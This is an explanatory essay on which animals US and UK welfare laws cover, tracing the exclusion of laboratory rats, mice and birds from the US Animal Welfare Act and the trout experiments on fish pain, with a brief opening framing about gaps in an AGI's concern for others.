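# Does animal welfare law protect the animals most like us, and what would that mean for an AGI's treatment of people?

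## What do animal welfare laws count as an animal?

Some animal welfare laws forbid cruelty, some set standards for cages, feeding and veterinary care, and some require officials to consider animals when they make policy. Few cover all animals. The US federal law that sets standards of care for laboratory hamsters does not cover mice bred for research. In England, an owner who neglects a goldfish may commit an offence under a statute that does not protect hermit crabs.

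A popular explanation for gaps like these is that lawmakers protect the animals that resemble people. If that is right, it may also matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to learn and do the full range of things humans do. An AGI might one day run on social instincts modelled on human ones, and its concern for others could then have similar gaps.

A welfare law's scope is the set of animals it counts as "animals", and its content is how it requires people to treat them. Content can differ a good deal between animals within scope. In the United States, for example, researchers must meet special standards for the exercise of dogs and the psychological well-being of nonhuman primates, according to *The Animal Welfare Act*, a history of the law from the US Department of Agriculture. Resemblance to humans may well influence rules like these, but an animal gets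 no protection at all unless it is within scope.

### Four laws and whom they bind

Congress passed the US Animal Welfare Act (the US Act) in 1966 as the Laboratory Animal Welfare Act and has amended it several times since. Under the US Act, the Department of Agriculture enforces minimum standards of care at research facilities, animal dealers, exhibitors such as zoos and circuses, and companies that transport animals. The US Act does not cover ordinary pet owners, most retail pet shops, or farms. State and local law typically governs the treatment of animals raised for food or fibre, according to the *Animal Welfare Act* page of the department's National Agricultural Library.

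The UK's Animal Welfare Act 2006 applies to people in general, mainly in England and Wales. The Act makes it an offence to cause an animal unnecessary suffering, and requires anyone responsible for an animal to meet its needs, including a suitable diet and environment and protection from pain, injury and disease. Courts can imprison offenders.

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 (the UK 2022 Act) binds ministers and sets no rules for how farmers or cooks handle animals. It set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether the government has paid "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals. The Secretary of State must answer each report in Parliament within three months. According to the government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, animal welfare need not take precedence over other considerations.

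Under the UK's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, anyone who carries out a scientific procedure that may cause a protected animal pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm needs a licence. The project must also pass an assessment that weighs its harms against its benefits.

### Where lawmakers draw the line

Lawmakers in the two countries have used several definitions of which kinds of animals the law covers, and each definition in this table is broader than the one above it.

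| Line | Where it applies | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named species | US laboratories under the 1966 law | Dogs, cats, nonhuman primates, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits | All other animals |
| Warm-blooded animals | US Act since the 1970 amendment | Mammals and birds, with exceptions by use | Reptiles, amphibians, fish, invertebrates |
| Vertebrates | UK 2006 Act | Mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish | All invertebrates |
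| Vertebrates and cephalopods | UK 1986 Act since 2012 | The above, plus octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses | Crabs, lobsters, insects and other invertebrates |
| Vertebrates, cephalopods and decapods | UK 2022 Act | The above, plus crabs, lobsters, crayfish, shrimps and prawns | Insects, spiders, snails and other invertebrates |

A law that covers more kinds of animal doesn't necessarily protect them more strongly. The UK 2022 Act has the widest scope in the table but places no duties on the people who handle animals. A crab therefore counts as a sentient animal when the committee examines a government policy, but not when an English court hears a cruelty case. Scotland has its own cruelty law, and the guidance in the Scottish Government's *Animal Health and Welfare (Scotland) Act 2006* also excludes crustaceans and cephalopods from the meaning of "animal".

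Kind is only half of the matter, and the current US definition shows why. It stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*, and it begins with kinds: any live or dead dog, cat, monkey, guinea pig, hamster or rabbit, or "such other warm-blooded animal, as the Secretary may determine". The same sentence then turns to purpose. What the Secretary of Agriculture has to determine is whether the animal "is being used, or is intended for use" in research, testing or exhibition, or as a pet. After that come the exclusions:

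- birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus*, if "bred for use in research" (Congress added this one in 2002);
- horses, unless researchers use them;
- other farm animals, if people use them for food or fibre, or in work to improve breeding, nutrition or production.

One sentence thus limits coverage by both kind of animal and purpose, and the two limits interact. A horse counts as an animal under the US Act when it is used in a drug study but not when it is kept at a riding school. A rat is excluded only if it was bred for research. A further sentence covers all dogs, including those kept for hunting, security or breeding. The definition includes the word "dead" because dealers also supply carcasses to laboratories and schools. The definition sets the scope of a regulated trade and does not classify creatures by whether they can suffer.

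The UK laws also limit protection by use and setting. The cruelty offences in the UK 2006 Act cover kinds of animal commonly domesticated in the British Islands, whether or not anyone controls the individual, so stray dogs and feral cats are protected. Other vertebrates are protected only while they are under human control or not living in a wild state. The Act does not apply at sea, and according to an overview on animallaw.info, a legal reference site, it also excludes animals in the normal course of fishing and in lawful research. So although fish count as animals under the Act, it does not protect many of the fish that people kill.

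Definitions of "animal" also vary beyond these four laws. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* (2026) compares ten pieces of UK legislation. The regulations on farmed animals leave out fish, the law on veterinary surgery mentions only birds and reptiles by name, and the regulations on veterinary medicines include bees. A law on dangerous wild animals includes spiders and scorpions, though being listed in a law does not always protect an animal. The committee called these differences scientifically unjustifiable and argued that all sentient animals should receive equivalent protection whatever people use them for. It also expected economic interests to influence any attempt to widen the laws. Meredith and Hawkins (2026) wrote the opinion for the committee. The committee's chair sent it to a House of Commons committee,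 noting that it was not a formal report requiring a government response.

### Sentience and nociception

The UK debate centres on sentience. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard definition: the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, pleasure, hunger, warmth or boredom. A sentient animal need not reflect on its feelings or understand those of others. Some official bodies use the word more narrowly, for the capacity to experience pain, distress or harm. Birch and colleagues prefer the wider meaning but concentrate on negative feelings because those matter most to welfare law.

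Nociception is the detection of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli, such as extreme heat or a break in the skin, by specialised receptors in the nervous system. It often leads to pain in humans, but it can occur without any feeling. When a person touches a hot stove, the hand starts to pull back before the pain arrives, so the pain cannot be what moves it. An animal's jerking away from heat therefore shows that it detects the heat, but not that it feels anything. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) likewise states in the notes to its definition of pain that activity in sensory neurons alone does not establish that pain is present.

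The explanatory notes to the UK's *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, written by the environment and farming ministry (Defra), justify limiting the Act to vertebrates on the ground that they were then "the only demonstrably sentient animals". Ministers may add invertebrates, but only if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can experience pain or suffering. The US Act gives the Secretary of Agriculture a comparable power over warm-blooded animals, but that power depends on how people use the animal, not on whether it can suffer.

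### Three meanings of "like us"

The claim that lawmakers protect the animals most like us is hard to assess without knowing what kind of likeness is meant. There are at least three possible kinds, and the animals most like us in one way are not always the most like us in another.

One measure of similarity to humans is relatedness by descent. Biologists can estimate how long ago two species last shared an ancestor, known as their divergence time, and a shorter time means a closer relative. Chimpanzees are very close to humans on this measure. Invertebrates are very distant, having evolved separately from humans for more than 500 million years, according to Birch and colleagues. Descent cannot explain every legal distinction. Octopuses and garden snails are both molluscs and equally distant from humans, yet the UK 2022 Act covers octopuses and leaves out snails.

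Another is likeness in looks and behaviour: a face, a voice, a gesture that people recognise. In *Working with and for Animals*, Nussbaum (2017) retells how the Roman general Pompey staged a fight between men and elephants in 55 BC. The trapped elephants seemed to plead with the crowd, gesturing and wailing. The spectators rose and cursed Pompey, and Cicero wrote that they felt the elephants had something in common with the human race. Such perceptible features are similarity cues, and they can mislead. An animal may suffer without any expression that a human can read, or it may produce humanlike behaviour that has little to do with its ordinary life. Nussbaum makes the second complaint about apes trained to use sign language, and she knows of no case in which apes have carried it back into the wild.

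The third meaning is likeness in the capacity to suffer. An octopus could share this with humans while having almost nothing else in common with them. Birch and colleagues compare this capacity with eyesight. A cephalopod's eye is organised very differently from a mammal's, but nobody concludes that cephalopods are blind. The three meanings are partly related, though. Scientists treat brain structures that other mammals share with humans as strong evidence that those mammals feel, so likeness by descent is often a sign of likeness in suffering.

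### The explanations on offer

Much of the writing on animals' likeness to humans is about what lawmakers ought to do, which is a separate question from what they actually do. The legal activist Steven Wise has sought limited rights for great apes, elephants, whales and dolphins because of their humanlike capacities. Nussbaum calls this the "So Like Us" approach, and objects that it still ranks humans above other animals and offers nothing to pigs or chickens. The article *Similarity or Difference as a Basis for Justice* gives the general argument that a just society treats like entities alike, so animals that share the characteristics we think define humans should have equivalent protection. Someone could reject this reasoning as ethics and still think it fairly describes how existing laws came about.

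The descriptive claim is that the law protects animals according to how closely they resemble humans. It is most distinctive when resemblance means relatedness or similar looks and behaviour, because similarity in the capacity to suffer is hard to separate from a rival explanation discussed below. If the claim is correct, laws would start with the animals people find most humanlike and extend to less humanlike ones. They would not leave out an animal while covering less humanlike ones, and changing what people use an animal for would not affect whether it is covered.

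A different explanation is that legislators protect animals when doing so is cheap or when people keep them as companions, and hold back when a large industry depends on them. If so, we would expect exceptions to be based on purpose and to fall on animals that people use in great numbers. The US exclusions for livestock appear to fit that pattern, although their wording does not show why Congress adopted them.

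Another possible explanation is that protection follows evidence of suffering. If so, its scope should change when the science changes, and it should be the same whether the animal is in a laboratory, on a farm or in a fishing net. The UK 2006 Act makes such evidence a test for adding invertebrates, and Parliament widened the bill that became the UK 2022 Act after the review by Birch and colleagues appeared. If evidence alone determined protection, we would expect ministers to have used the same evidence to bring crabs and octopuses into the cruelty law, but they have not.

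More than one of these explanations may be true of the same law. For instance, both resemblance to humans and the scientific evidence available in 2006 would have led lawmakers to protect roughly the vertebrates, so a law that does this does little to distinguish the two explanations. Cases where the explanations predict different laws are more useful. A pig is as closely related to humans and as able to suffer in a medical laboratory as on a farm, but the US Act applies to it only in the laboratory.

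## Why does the US Animal Welfare Act leave out laboratory rats, mice and birds?

According to estimates in Henry Cohen's legal history *The Animal Welfare Act*, rats and mice make up 90 or 95 percent of the animals in American laboratories. The US Act leaves out nearly all of them, so it covers only about five or ten percent of laboratory animals. The exclusion was a Department of Agriculture rule for three decades before Congress wrote it into the statute in 2002. During that time, welfare groups, research institutions and the department fought over whether the department had the power to make the rule. The reasons they gave are the best evidence of why the exclusion exists.

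### Stolen dogs and six kinds of animal

The campaign that produced the 1966 law was mainly about dogs. *Laboratory Animals*, a guide to the dispute by the law librarian Paulus-Jagric, describes a February 1966 article in *Life* magazine with photographs of a raid on a dog dealer's compound in Maryland. *Life* reported that laboratories needed almost two million dogs a year, and cited a Humane Society estimate that thieves had taken half of all missing pets. By April the House Agriculture Committee had received more than 30,000 letters and cards. The House passed its version of the bill 352 to 10, and the Senate vote was unanimous.

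Congress wanted to stop dealers from selling stolen pets to laboratories and to improve the treatment of some laboratory animals. It applied the new standards of care to only six kinds: dogs, cats, monkeys, rabbits, hamsters and guinea pigs. Some competing bills would have covered every vertebrate in federally funded research. According to Cohen, the committees never explained in their reports why they picked these six. Fear of theft explains why Congress included dogs and cats but not why it included hamsters. Affection and resemblance may both have played a part, since rabbits, hamsters and guinea pigs are common pets and monkeys are close relatives of humans, but that is a guess.

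### A phrase with two readings

In December 1970 Congress extended the US Act to any other warm-blooded animal that "the Secretary may determine is being used" in research or exhibition, or as a pet. That wording could mean that the Secretary of Agriculture only has to establish whether people use the animal for one of those purposes. On that reading, the law covered rats from the start, because nobody doubted that laboratories used them. But it could also mean that the Secretary may choose which warm-blooded species to cover.

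The House committee's report supports both readings. It described the bill as covering the warm-blooded animals that the Secretary designated, "with only limited and specifically defined exceptions", but it also expected him to add species "as permitted by available funds and manpower". The drafting history is no clearer. In *Alternatives Research & Development Foundation v. Glickman*, a later case on the exclusion, Judge Huvelle (2000) noted that in 1970 Congress had turned down both a draft that covered all warm-blooded animals and an amendment to cover any warm-blooded animal "as determined by the Secretary".

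Bob Dole, a former senator who had helped revise the US Act, wrote in 2001 that it was meant to include birds, mice and rats. His letter appears in *The Exclusion of Mice, Rats, and Birds* (2017), an article from the American Anti-Vivisection Society (AAVS), which campaigns against animal experiments. Dole wrote decades after the 1970 vote and in support of one side of the dispute, so his letter isn't conclusive evidence of what Congress intended.

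The department had been uneasy about the extension from the beginning. While Congress was considering an earlier draft, the Under Secretary of Agriculture wrote to the committee suggesting that a different department run the programme. A year to the day after the amendment became law, the department issued regulations that covered warm-blooded animals in general but excluded birds, rats and mice. It had received comments from 352 people and listed the definition of "animal" among the topics they raised, but the final rule did not explain the exclusion. When Paulus-Jagric asked for the comments in 2004, officials told her that the archive had most likely destroyed them in 1991. The department's original reasons are therefore unknown, and the reasons on record date from later, when it had to defend the rule against challenges.

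### The department's defence

The department reopened its regulations in 1987, after Congress passed amendments requiring laboratories to minimise animals' pain and to consider alternatives to painful procedures. More than a thousand people wrote to ask it to include rats, mice and birds. In 1989 the department replied that it had the authority to regulate them but that writing standards would take time and delay its other new rules. It also clarified that its rules covered wild rats and mice and excluded only laboratory-bred ones. The final regulation that year contained the wording on genus and breeding that Congress later put into the statute.

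The Animal Legal Defense Fund and the Humane Society of the United States petitioned the department to drop the exclusion. The department refused in June 1990, citing limited staff and funds, and the two groups sued along with two individuals. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Madigan* (1992), Judge Charles Richey ruled that the exclusion was arbitrary and capricious, which is a ground for a federal court to strike down an agency's decision.

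He held that Congress had asked the Secretary to find out which animals people used, not to choose among them, and the department admitted that laboratories used birds, rats and mice. He also found that the department had sometimes read the law this way. When researchers asked it to exclude gerbils, which the statute does not mention either, it answered that it had no authority to do so.

The department had defended the exclusion mainly on cost. Its officials calculated that covering birds, rats and mice would double or triple the inspectors' workload and weaken enforcement for other animals. The journalist Jeffrey Mervis also reported at the time, in *Ruling On Lab Rodents Could Reduce Oversight Of All Animal Sites*, that Richey's ruling could lead to fewer inspections. Richey replied to the department that many of the duties under the US Act fall on laboratories and need little action from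 the department. Suitable standards of care already existed, because the department had written general ones for warm-blooded animals. He was also unimpressed by the department's claim to be short of money, since the plaintiffs had shown that it had sought cuts to its own animal welfare budget and had once asked Congress to abolish the programme.

Richey recorded no argument from the department that rats and mice suffer less than the animals it protected. One of the plaintiffs, William Strauss, had stated under oath that rats and mice can feel pain because they have complex nervous systems. The department briefly conceded in its analysis that regulation would help to minimise pain in experiments, and Richey faulted officials for not taking this benefit into account.

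Richey told the department to reconsider but did not order it to write new rules. The department appealed. According to Tischler, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, it then argued for the first time that it had never determined that laboratories were using rats, mice and birds.

The appeal court did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful. It asked instead whether the plaintiffs had standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Espy* (1994), which the Animal Legal & Historical Center publishes on animallaw.info, the judges found that none of them did:

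- Patricia Knowles, a psychobiologist, had seen laboratories mistreat rats and mice, but she had left such work in 1988 and had no definite date for returning.
- Strauss, who sat on a laboratory's oversight committee, had only a general interest in seeing the law enforced.
- The two organisations wanted information about laboratory conditions, which the court did not regard as an interest that the US Act protects.

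One judge, Stephen Williams, thought Knowles did have standing, because she could have avoided the injury only by abandoning the career she had trained for. The majority set aside Richey's judgment and ordered the case dismissed.

### The settlement that Congress stopped

In 1998 the same appeal court made it easier to sue. In a case about zoo primates, it accepted that a regular visitor distressed by seeing animals kept in inhumane conditions had standing. That year the Alternatives Research and Development Foundation, which promotes alternatives to animal experiments, petitioned the department to include rats, mice and birds, and in March 1999 it sued. Its fellow plaintiffs included Kristine Gausz, a psychology student who worked with rats at Beaver College and alleged that the rats lacked adequate food, water, housing and veterinary care.

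Huvelle held in June 2000 that if a zoo visitor could sue, so could a student who saw her laboratory's rats mistreated. She followed Richey in holding that the courts could review the exclusion. She did not strike it down, and acknowledged that the department's reading of the law might be reasonable. But the case could now go ahead. The department feared it would lose, and in September it settled, agreeing to write, within a reasonable time, a rule covering rats, mice and birds.

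Research organisations opposed the settlement, including the National Association for Biomedical Research, which lobbies for animal research, and the associations of American medical colleges and research universities. The biomedical association tried to join the lawsuit and overturn the settlement, but the courts refused (*Alternative Research & Development Foundation v. Veneman*, Environmental Law Reporter, 2002).

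The organisations had more success in Congress. In October 2000, within weeks of the settlement, Congress added a clause to the department's annual funding bill forbidding it to spend money on changing the definition of "animal". *Science* magazine reported that a medical school dean in Mississippi had telephoned Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the subcommittee for agricultural spending, and that Cochran had added the clause. Paulus-Jagric could not confirm this account and traced the wording to a House bill introduced by Representative Joe Skeen. *Science* called the clause a late lobbying victory for biomedical groups.

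The ban lasted one year. Congress's next funding law let the department work on a rule and collect comments, but not finalize it, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's news report *Regulation of laboratory rats, mice, and birds held up another year*.

### The Helms amendment

Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina then proposed to put the exclusion into the statute itself. On February 12, 2002 he offered an amendment to the Farm Bill, a large package of agricultural legislation, and his speech appears in the Congressional Record (2002), the official record of debates. He argued that:

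- Congress had always intended to leave these animals out, and the department had done so for more than 30 years;
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and the Food and Drug Administration already regulated 90 percent of the mice, rats and birds used in research;
- the new rules would cost researchers up to $280 million a year in reporting and paperwork, and would take them away from the search for cures.

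His first argument is weak because Congress left contradictory evidence about its intentions in 1970, and a long-standing practice does not show that the people who wrote the law wanted it. His other arguments partly conflict. If funders and regulators already oversaw nine in ten of these animals, many laboratories must already have been doing much of what the department would ask of them. Duplicate reporting could still be costly, but Helms did not say who had calculated the $280 million or how.

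The department's only figure was much smaller, but it was for the cost of inspections and left out what laboratories would spend. A 1990 study by its inspection service found that covering these animals would add 2,324 research sites to the 2,410 already regulated. Inspecting the new sites would cost at least $3.5 million a year, about a third of the animal care budget at the time.

Through a second Helms amendment, Congress told the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study how many facilities used rats, mice and birds and what it would cost to regulate them. The study could have given Congress better figures, but Congress provided no money for it. The council's staff asked the NIH and the department to pay, and neither did. An official at the council told Paulus-Jagric in 2004 that the agencies had decided the study was unnecessary because the law now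 excluded the animals.

The Senate approved the exclusion without debate in a late voice vote, according to Animal People's *Farm Bill amended to remove lab rats, mice, & birds from Animal Welfare Act protection* (2002). A voice vote leaves no record of how each senator voted. The House bill did not contain the exclusion, but the committee that reconciled the two bills kept it, and it became law in May 2002.

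### Birds outside the laboratory

The Helms amendment turned out to help some birds. The department's earlier regulations had excluded all birds, including those in zoos and the pet trade, but Congress excluded only birds "bred for use in research". *Animal Welfare; Definition of Animal* (APHIS, 2004) brought the regulations into line with the amendment, so they had to cover all other birds. (APHIS, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, enforces the US Act for the department.) On the same day, the department asked the public what the standards for those birds should be.

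Animal welfare groups sued over the delay in issuing standards, and in 2020 the appeals court held that the 2002 amendment required the department to issue them for birds not bred for research, according to a case summary on animallaw.info. The department published the standards in 2023.

AAVS (2026) and two other groups filed another lawsuit over these standards in June 2026. They object to an exemption for some bird breeders, which the department calls "de minimis", meaning too small to matter. If they win, the standards would apply to more breeders of birds for exhibition and the pet trade. They still would not protect birds bred for laboratories, because the statute itself has excluded those birds since 2002 and only Congress can change it. An index to the Congressional Record lists one attempt, a House bill of December 2012 to protect birds, rats and mice, which did not become law.

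### How many animals are affected

No one knows exactly how many rats and mice American laboratories use, because research facilities must report their use of covered animals to the Department of Agriculture every year but not their use of excluded ones. Without reports on the excluded animals, the effect of the exclusion is harder to measure.

Estimates of how many animals laboratories use differ widely. A congressional research office put the total for 1983 at 17 to 22 million or more, including 12 to 15 million rats and mice. AVMA gave a figure of 23 million rats and mice a year in its report on the spending bans. But AAVS estimated that laboratories used only about 16 million animals of all kinds in both 2002 and 2011.

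The AAVS estimate is an extrapolation from European figures. Laboratories in the European Union do report these animals, and about 93 percent of the animals they used were of kinds that the US Act leaves out, mainly rats, mice, birds and fish. AAVS assumed the same proportion for the United States and scaled up from the 1.1 million covered animals that American laboratories reported. If American scientists rely more heavily on mice than European ones do, the true total is higher. A small change in the percentage also makes a large difference, since at 95 percent the same calculation would give about 22 million.

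These uncertainties matter less for explaining why the exclusion exists. By all of these estimates, rats and mice are the majority of laboratory animals, and covering them would have increased the number of animals the department oversees many times over.

### The protection that remains

Excluded animals still have some protection. The Public Health Service, which includes the NIH, requires institutions that take its research money to follow its policy on laboratory animals, which covers all live vertebrates. Laboratories can also seek accreditation from AAALAC International, a private body that inspects animal care programmes. When the department published the foundation's petition in 1999, it said that most rats, mice and birds in biomedical research already had some protection of this kind, and Helms made the same point to the Senate.

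But the policy is a condition of funding, so it does not bind a company that pays for its own research, and accreditation is voluntary. Under the US Act, the department can impose fines and suspend licences, and violators can face criminal charges. AAVS describes the Act as the only federal law with enforcement authority across a broad range of research settings. Gausz's allegations also suggest that rats in some places had little effective protection, although no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

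The scientific community was more divided over coverage than the lobbying suggested. AAVS cites a 1999 survey of animal care committee members at 50 institutions, in which more than 73 percent wanted the US Act to include rats and mice and 69 percent wanted it to include pigeons. AAALAC International, the American Association for Laboratory Animal Science and the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble also supported inclusion. AAVS was an interested party, but the survey appeared in a journal for laboratory animal specialists. The committee members also knew what the extra work would involve, because they already reviewed experiments on covered animals.

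### A comparison among rodents

If lawmakers protected animals according to their likeness to humans, they should treat similar rodents similarly. The US Act does not do this.

| Rodent | Does the US Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea pig or hamster in a laboratory | Yes | Congress named both in 1966 |
| Gerbil in a laboratory | Yes | It is warm-blooded and no exclusion applies |
| Deer mouse bred for a laboratory | Yes | It belongs to the genus *Peromyscus*, not *Mus* |
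| Wild house mouse that researchers catch and use | Yes | Nobody bred it for research |
| Rat that a dealer breeds and sells as a pet | Yes | The dealer did not breed it for research |
| House mouse or brown rat bred for a laboratory | No | Congress excluded it in 2002 |

Relatedness cannot explain these differences. All rodents descend from a common ancestor that lived after their line split from the one leading to humans, so a hamster is no closer to us than a mouse is. Mice are also closer relatives of humans than dogs are. Appearance cannot explain the differences either, since most people would struggle to tell a deer mouse from a house mouse, and neither has a more human face or voice. The capacity to suffer does not seem to explain them, because a wild house mouse and a laboratory one can belong to the same species and have the same kind of nervous system.

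The excluded rodents are the ones that laboratories breed and use in enormous numbers. Covering gerbils costs the department and the research industry little, because scientists use few of them. Covering purpose-bred mice would have nearly doubled the number of sites to inspect. This fits the explanation that lawmakers are less willing to protect animals when doing so is expensive and an organised industry would have to pay.

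Meanwhile, the department has been strict with some very small businesses. According to its own history, *The Animal Welfare Act*, it extended its licensing rules in 2004 to people who breed small exotic mammals such as spiny mice and hedgehogs. Someone with more than three breeding females may now need a licence, while a company can breed thousands of ordinary laboratory mice without one.

Cost explains only part of the exclusion. Covering dogs in 1966 was also expensive, if laboratories really needed almost two million of them a year, but Congress did it anyway because the public was furious about stolen pets. Lawmakers seem to have weighed the cost of protecting an animal against the number of people who would complain if they didn't. An animal's likeness to humans could affect that number, but people bond with dogs more because they live with them than because they see a resemblance.

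### Were rats excluded because people dislike them?

Another reply, which has some merit, is that rats and mice were easy to leave out because people think of them as pests. Tens of thousands of people wrote to Congress in 1966 after reading about dogs, but only about a thousand wrote to the department in the late 1980s about rats, mice and birds. A senator who spoke up for laboratory rats in 2002 could expect little thanks from voters. Dislike might also help explain why Congress named hamsters and guinea pigs in 1966 but not rats, which laboratories were already using in large numbers.

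However, that explanation doesn't account for where the line now falls. The rats that people fear and poison are wild ones, and the department confirmed in 1989 that its rules covered wild rats used in research. It left out the clean, tame rats bred for laboratories. It also left out birds, which many people love and keep as pets. Committee members in the 1999 survey supported protecting rats and mice slightly more than protecting pigeons.

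People rarely cite dislike of an animal in official documents, so the fact that the department's defence doesn't mention it proves little. Dislike may well have made the exclusion politically easier. But dislike of rats would have given a lawmaker no reason to cover wild rats or to exclude laboratory finches.

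## Why were fish and invertebrates left unprotected for so long?

A fish's legal protection depends on the country it is in and what people are doing to it. Britain's first law on animal experiments, the Cruelty to Animals Act 1876, required scientists to hold a licence for painful experiments on live vertebrates, including fish, but expressly excluded invertebrates. Congress did not regulate the treatment of laboratory animals until 1966, and the Animal Welfare Act still does not cover fish. On farms, in slaughterhouses and at sea, fish have little protection in either country.

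| Setting | UK (mainly England and Wales) | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The UK 1986 Act protects fish once they can feed independently | The US Act does not cover fish, but Public Health Service policy does at institutions that take its money |
| Home aquarium | The UK 2006 Act forbids cruelty and imposes a duty of care | The US Act does not apply, and state cruelty laws vary |
| Farm | The UK 2006 Act applies, but the detailed regulations on farmed animals leave out fish | The US Act does not apply |
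| Slaughter | A general duty to spare fish avoidable suffering, without the detailed stunning rules for mammals and poultry | The federal law on humane slaughter does not cover fish |
| Commercial fishing | The UK 2006 Act exempts the normal course of fishing | The US Act does not apply |

Veterinary law also leaves a gap in the protection of fish. According to the Animal Sentience Committee, the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons interprets the Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 as deliberately omitting them. People who are not vets may therefore diagnose sick fish, implant tracking devices in them and, on fish farms, anaesthetise them every week to check for disease. Two veterinary associations want Parliament to add fish to the law. The committee expects this would require new exemptions so that trained non-vets could continue some of the work.

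### Warm blood and backbones

In 1970, Congress limited the US Act to warm-blooded animals, which generate their own heat to keep a steady body temperature. It is unclear why. Letting the Secretary of Agriculture add only mammals and birds kept the possible additions manageable, but body temperature has no obvious connection with the ability to suffer.

Warm blood is also a poor guide to relatedness. Birds descend from reptiles, so chickens and lizards are equally distantly related to us, yet the US Act can cover only the chicken. Warm blood is a better guide to which animals look and behave like us, since most mammals and birds are warm to the touch, make sounds we can hear and look after their young. It is not a very good guide to how people used animals, since Americans in 1970 also kept goldfish and turtles as pets and used frogs in laboratories.

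The line between animals with and without backbones is older, and it follows descent exactly, because vertebrates make up a single branch of the animal family tree. Fish are on that branch but are only distantly related to us. In *The Sentience of Fish* (2026), Donovan puts the last common ancestor of fish and humans at roughly 450 million years ago. A British cruelty statute of 1911 named fish among the captive animals it protected, so captive fish had some protection well before the UK 2006 Act.

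Defra limited protection to vertebrates in 2006 because it considered no other animals demonstrably sentient. Parliament can't have drawn the same line in 1876 for that reason, because nobody had yet shown that fish even have nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect injury. The best-known evidence that they do came from experiments on rainbow trout early this century.

### The trout experiments

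Victoria Braithwaite and Mike Gentle started the project in Scotland in 1999 with public research money and recruited Lynne Sneddon to work on it, according to *Current state of fish behaviour & welfare research*, an editorial in Braithwaite's memory. In *Do fishes have nociceptors?*, Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003) tested whether trout have nociceptors in their skin and how the fish behave when something harmful stimulates them. They studied the anatomy of the nerves, recorded their electrical activity, and found nociceptors on the head, including around the lips and gill cover. Sneddon described the properties of these nociceptors as identical to those in mammals.

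The researchers then injected the lips of some trout with acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, or with bee venom. Both cause pain in humans. They gave other trout harmless salt water or only handled them. According to *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, a later review, all the fish breathed faster and stopped eating, but the effects lasted longer after acid or venom. The fish given acid or venom also rocked from side to side on their fins while resting on the gravel, and the acid group rubbed their lips against the gravel and the tank walls. Their general swimming and use of a shelter did not change.

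In a separate experiment, reported in *The Evidence for Pain in Fish*, Sneddon (2003) tested whether a painkiller would reverse these effects. She trained 25 trout to come to a feeding ring when a light went on, and divided them into five groups of five. One group received acid in the lips, one acid and an injection of morphine, one salt water, one morphine alone, and one only handling. She anaesthetised the fish for the injections and began observing them half an hour later.

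| Measure | Acid | Acid and morphine | Groups without acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before eating again | About 170 minutes | About 80 minutes | About 80 minutes |
| Rocking, times per minute | 0.53 | 0.02 | None |
| Rubbing lips, times per minute | 0.80 | 0.09 | None |
| Gill beats per minute (about 52 before treatment) | About 93 | About 67 | About 67 |

Sneddon argued that fish can probably perceive pain, because rocking and rubbing are too complex to be simple reflexes and a drug that relieves pain in humans nearly stopped them. Another trout study, *Novel Object Test*, supported this conclusion. Healthy trout are wary of an unfamiliar object, but trout injected with acid were less wary, as if distracted. Morphine restored their wariness.

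The morphine experiment was small, and the amounts printed in the paper work out to three grams per kilogram of fish, far above the 40 milligrams per kilogram that other fish researchers used later. The higher figure may be a misprint. If it isn't, the drug might simply have sedated the fish, although the trout given only morphine swam as much as the others.

### The cortex objection

James Rose, a zoologist at the University of Wyoming, denied in *A critique of the paper* that the first trout study offered any legitimate evidence of pain. He later developed the case with six other scientists in *Can fish really feel pain?* (Rose, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2014), which begins by distinguishing nociception from pain. A patient whose arm is numb can watch a surgeon cut into the hand and feel nothing, even though the nociceptors there are firing intensely. Finding nociceptors in a trout's lips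 therefore does not show that the trout feels anything.

Skeptics of fish pain also rejected the idea that complex behaviour is a sign of pain. Rats with no brain above the midbrain still struggle against a feeding tube, try to bite a syringe and lick the place where the needle went in. Mammals with a severed spinal cord and fish without a forebrain can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus. If these animals feel nothing, then neither avoiding a stimulus nor attending to a wound proves that an animal is in pain.

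The paper then argued that fish lack the brain structures needed for pain. In humans, pain depends on activity in parts of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and the regions it treats as essential exist only in mammals. In *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), Brian Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, made a similar argument from the principle that structure determines function. He held that the cortex is both necessary and sufficient for pain in humans. Since fish brains lack many of the same structures, he inferred that fish do not feel pain.

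Rose and colleagues had several complaints about the trout results themselves:

- An injection that would be agonising for a person did not change how much the trout swam, and they were eating again within three hours.
- Acid-injected trout rubbed their lips but venom-injected trout did not, although both were supposed to be in pain.
- The researchers explained the delay in eating as the fish protecting a sore mouth, which fits badly with rubbing the same mouth on gravel.
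- Acid may have leaked onto the gills and irritated them, which could explain the faster breathing.
- Other researchers repeated the experiment without anaesthetic and saw no rocking, so the rocking may have been unsteadiness as the anaesthetic wore off.

The failed replication is the most serious of these objections. Faster breathing is one of the few effects that both laboratories found, and a fish can breathe faster without feeling anything. But unsteadiness from the anaesthetic does not easily explain the rocking, because every group in Sneddon's morphine experiment was anaesthetised and only the fish given acid rocked.

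Rose and his co-authors also pointed out that C fibres, the nerve fibres responsible for the worst pain in humans, are rare in bony fish, and that scientists have not found them in the sharks and rays they have examined. Fish often feed and swim normally soon after surgery. These facts are evidence against fish feeling pain as intense as ours, but weaker evidence against their feeling any pain, because bony fish have plenty of the faster fibres that signal injury.

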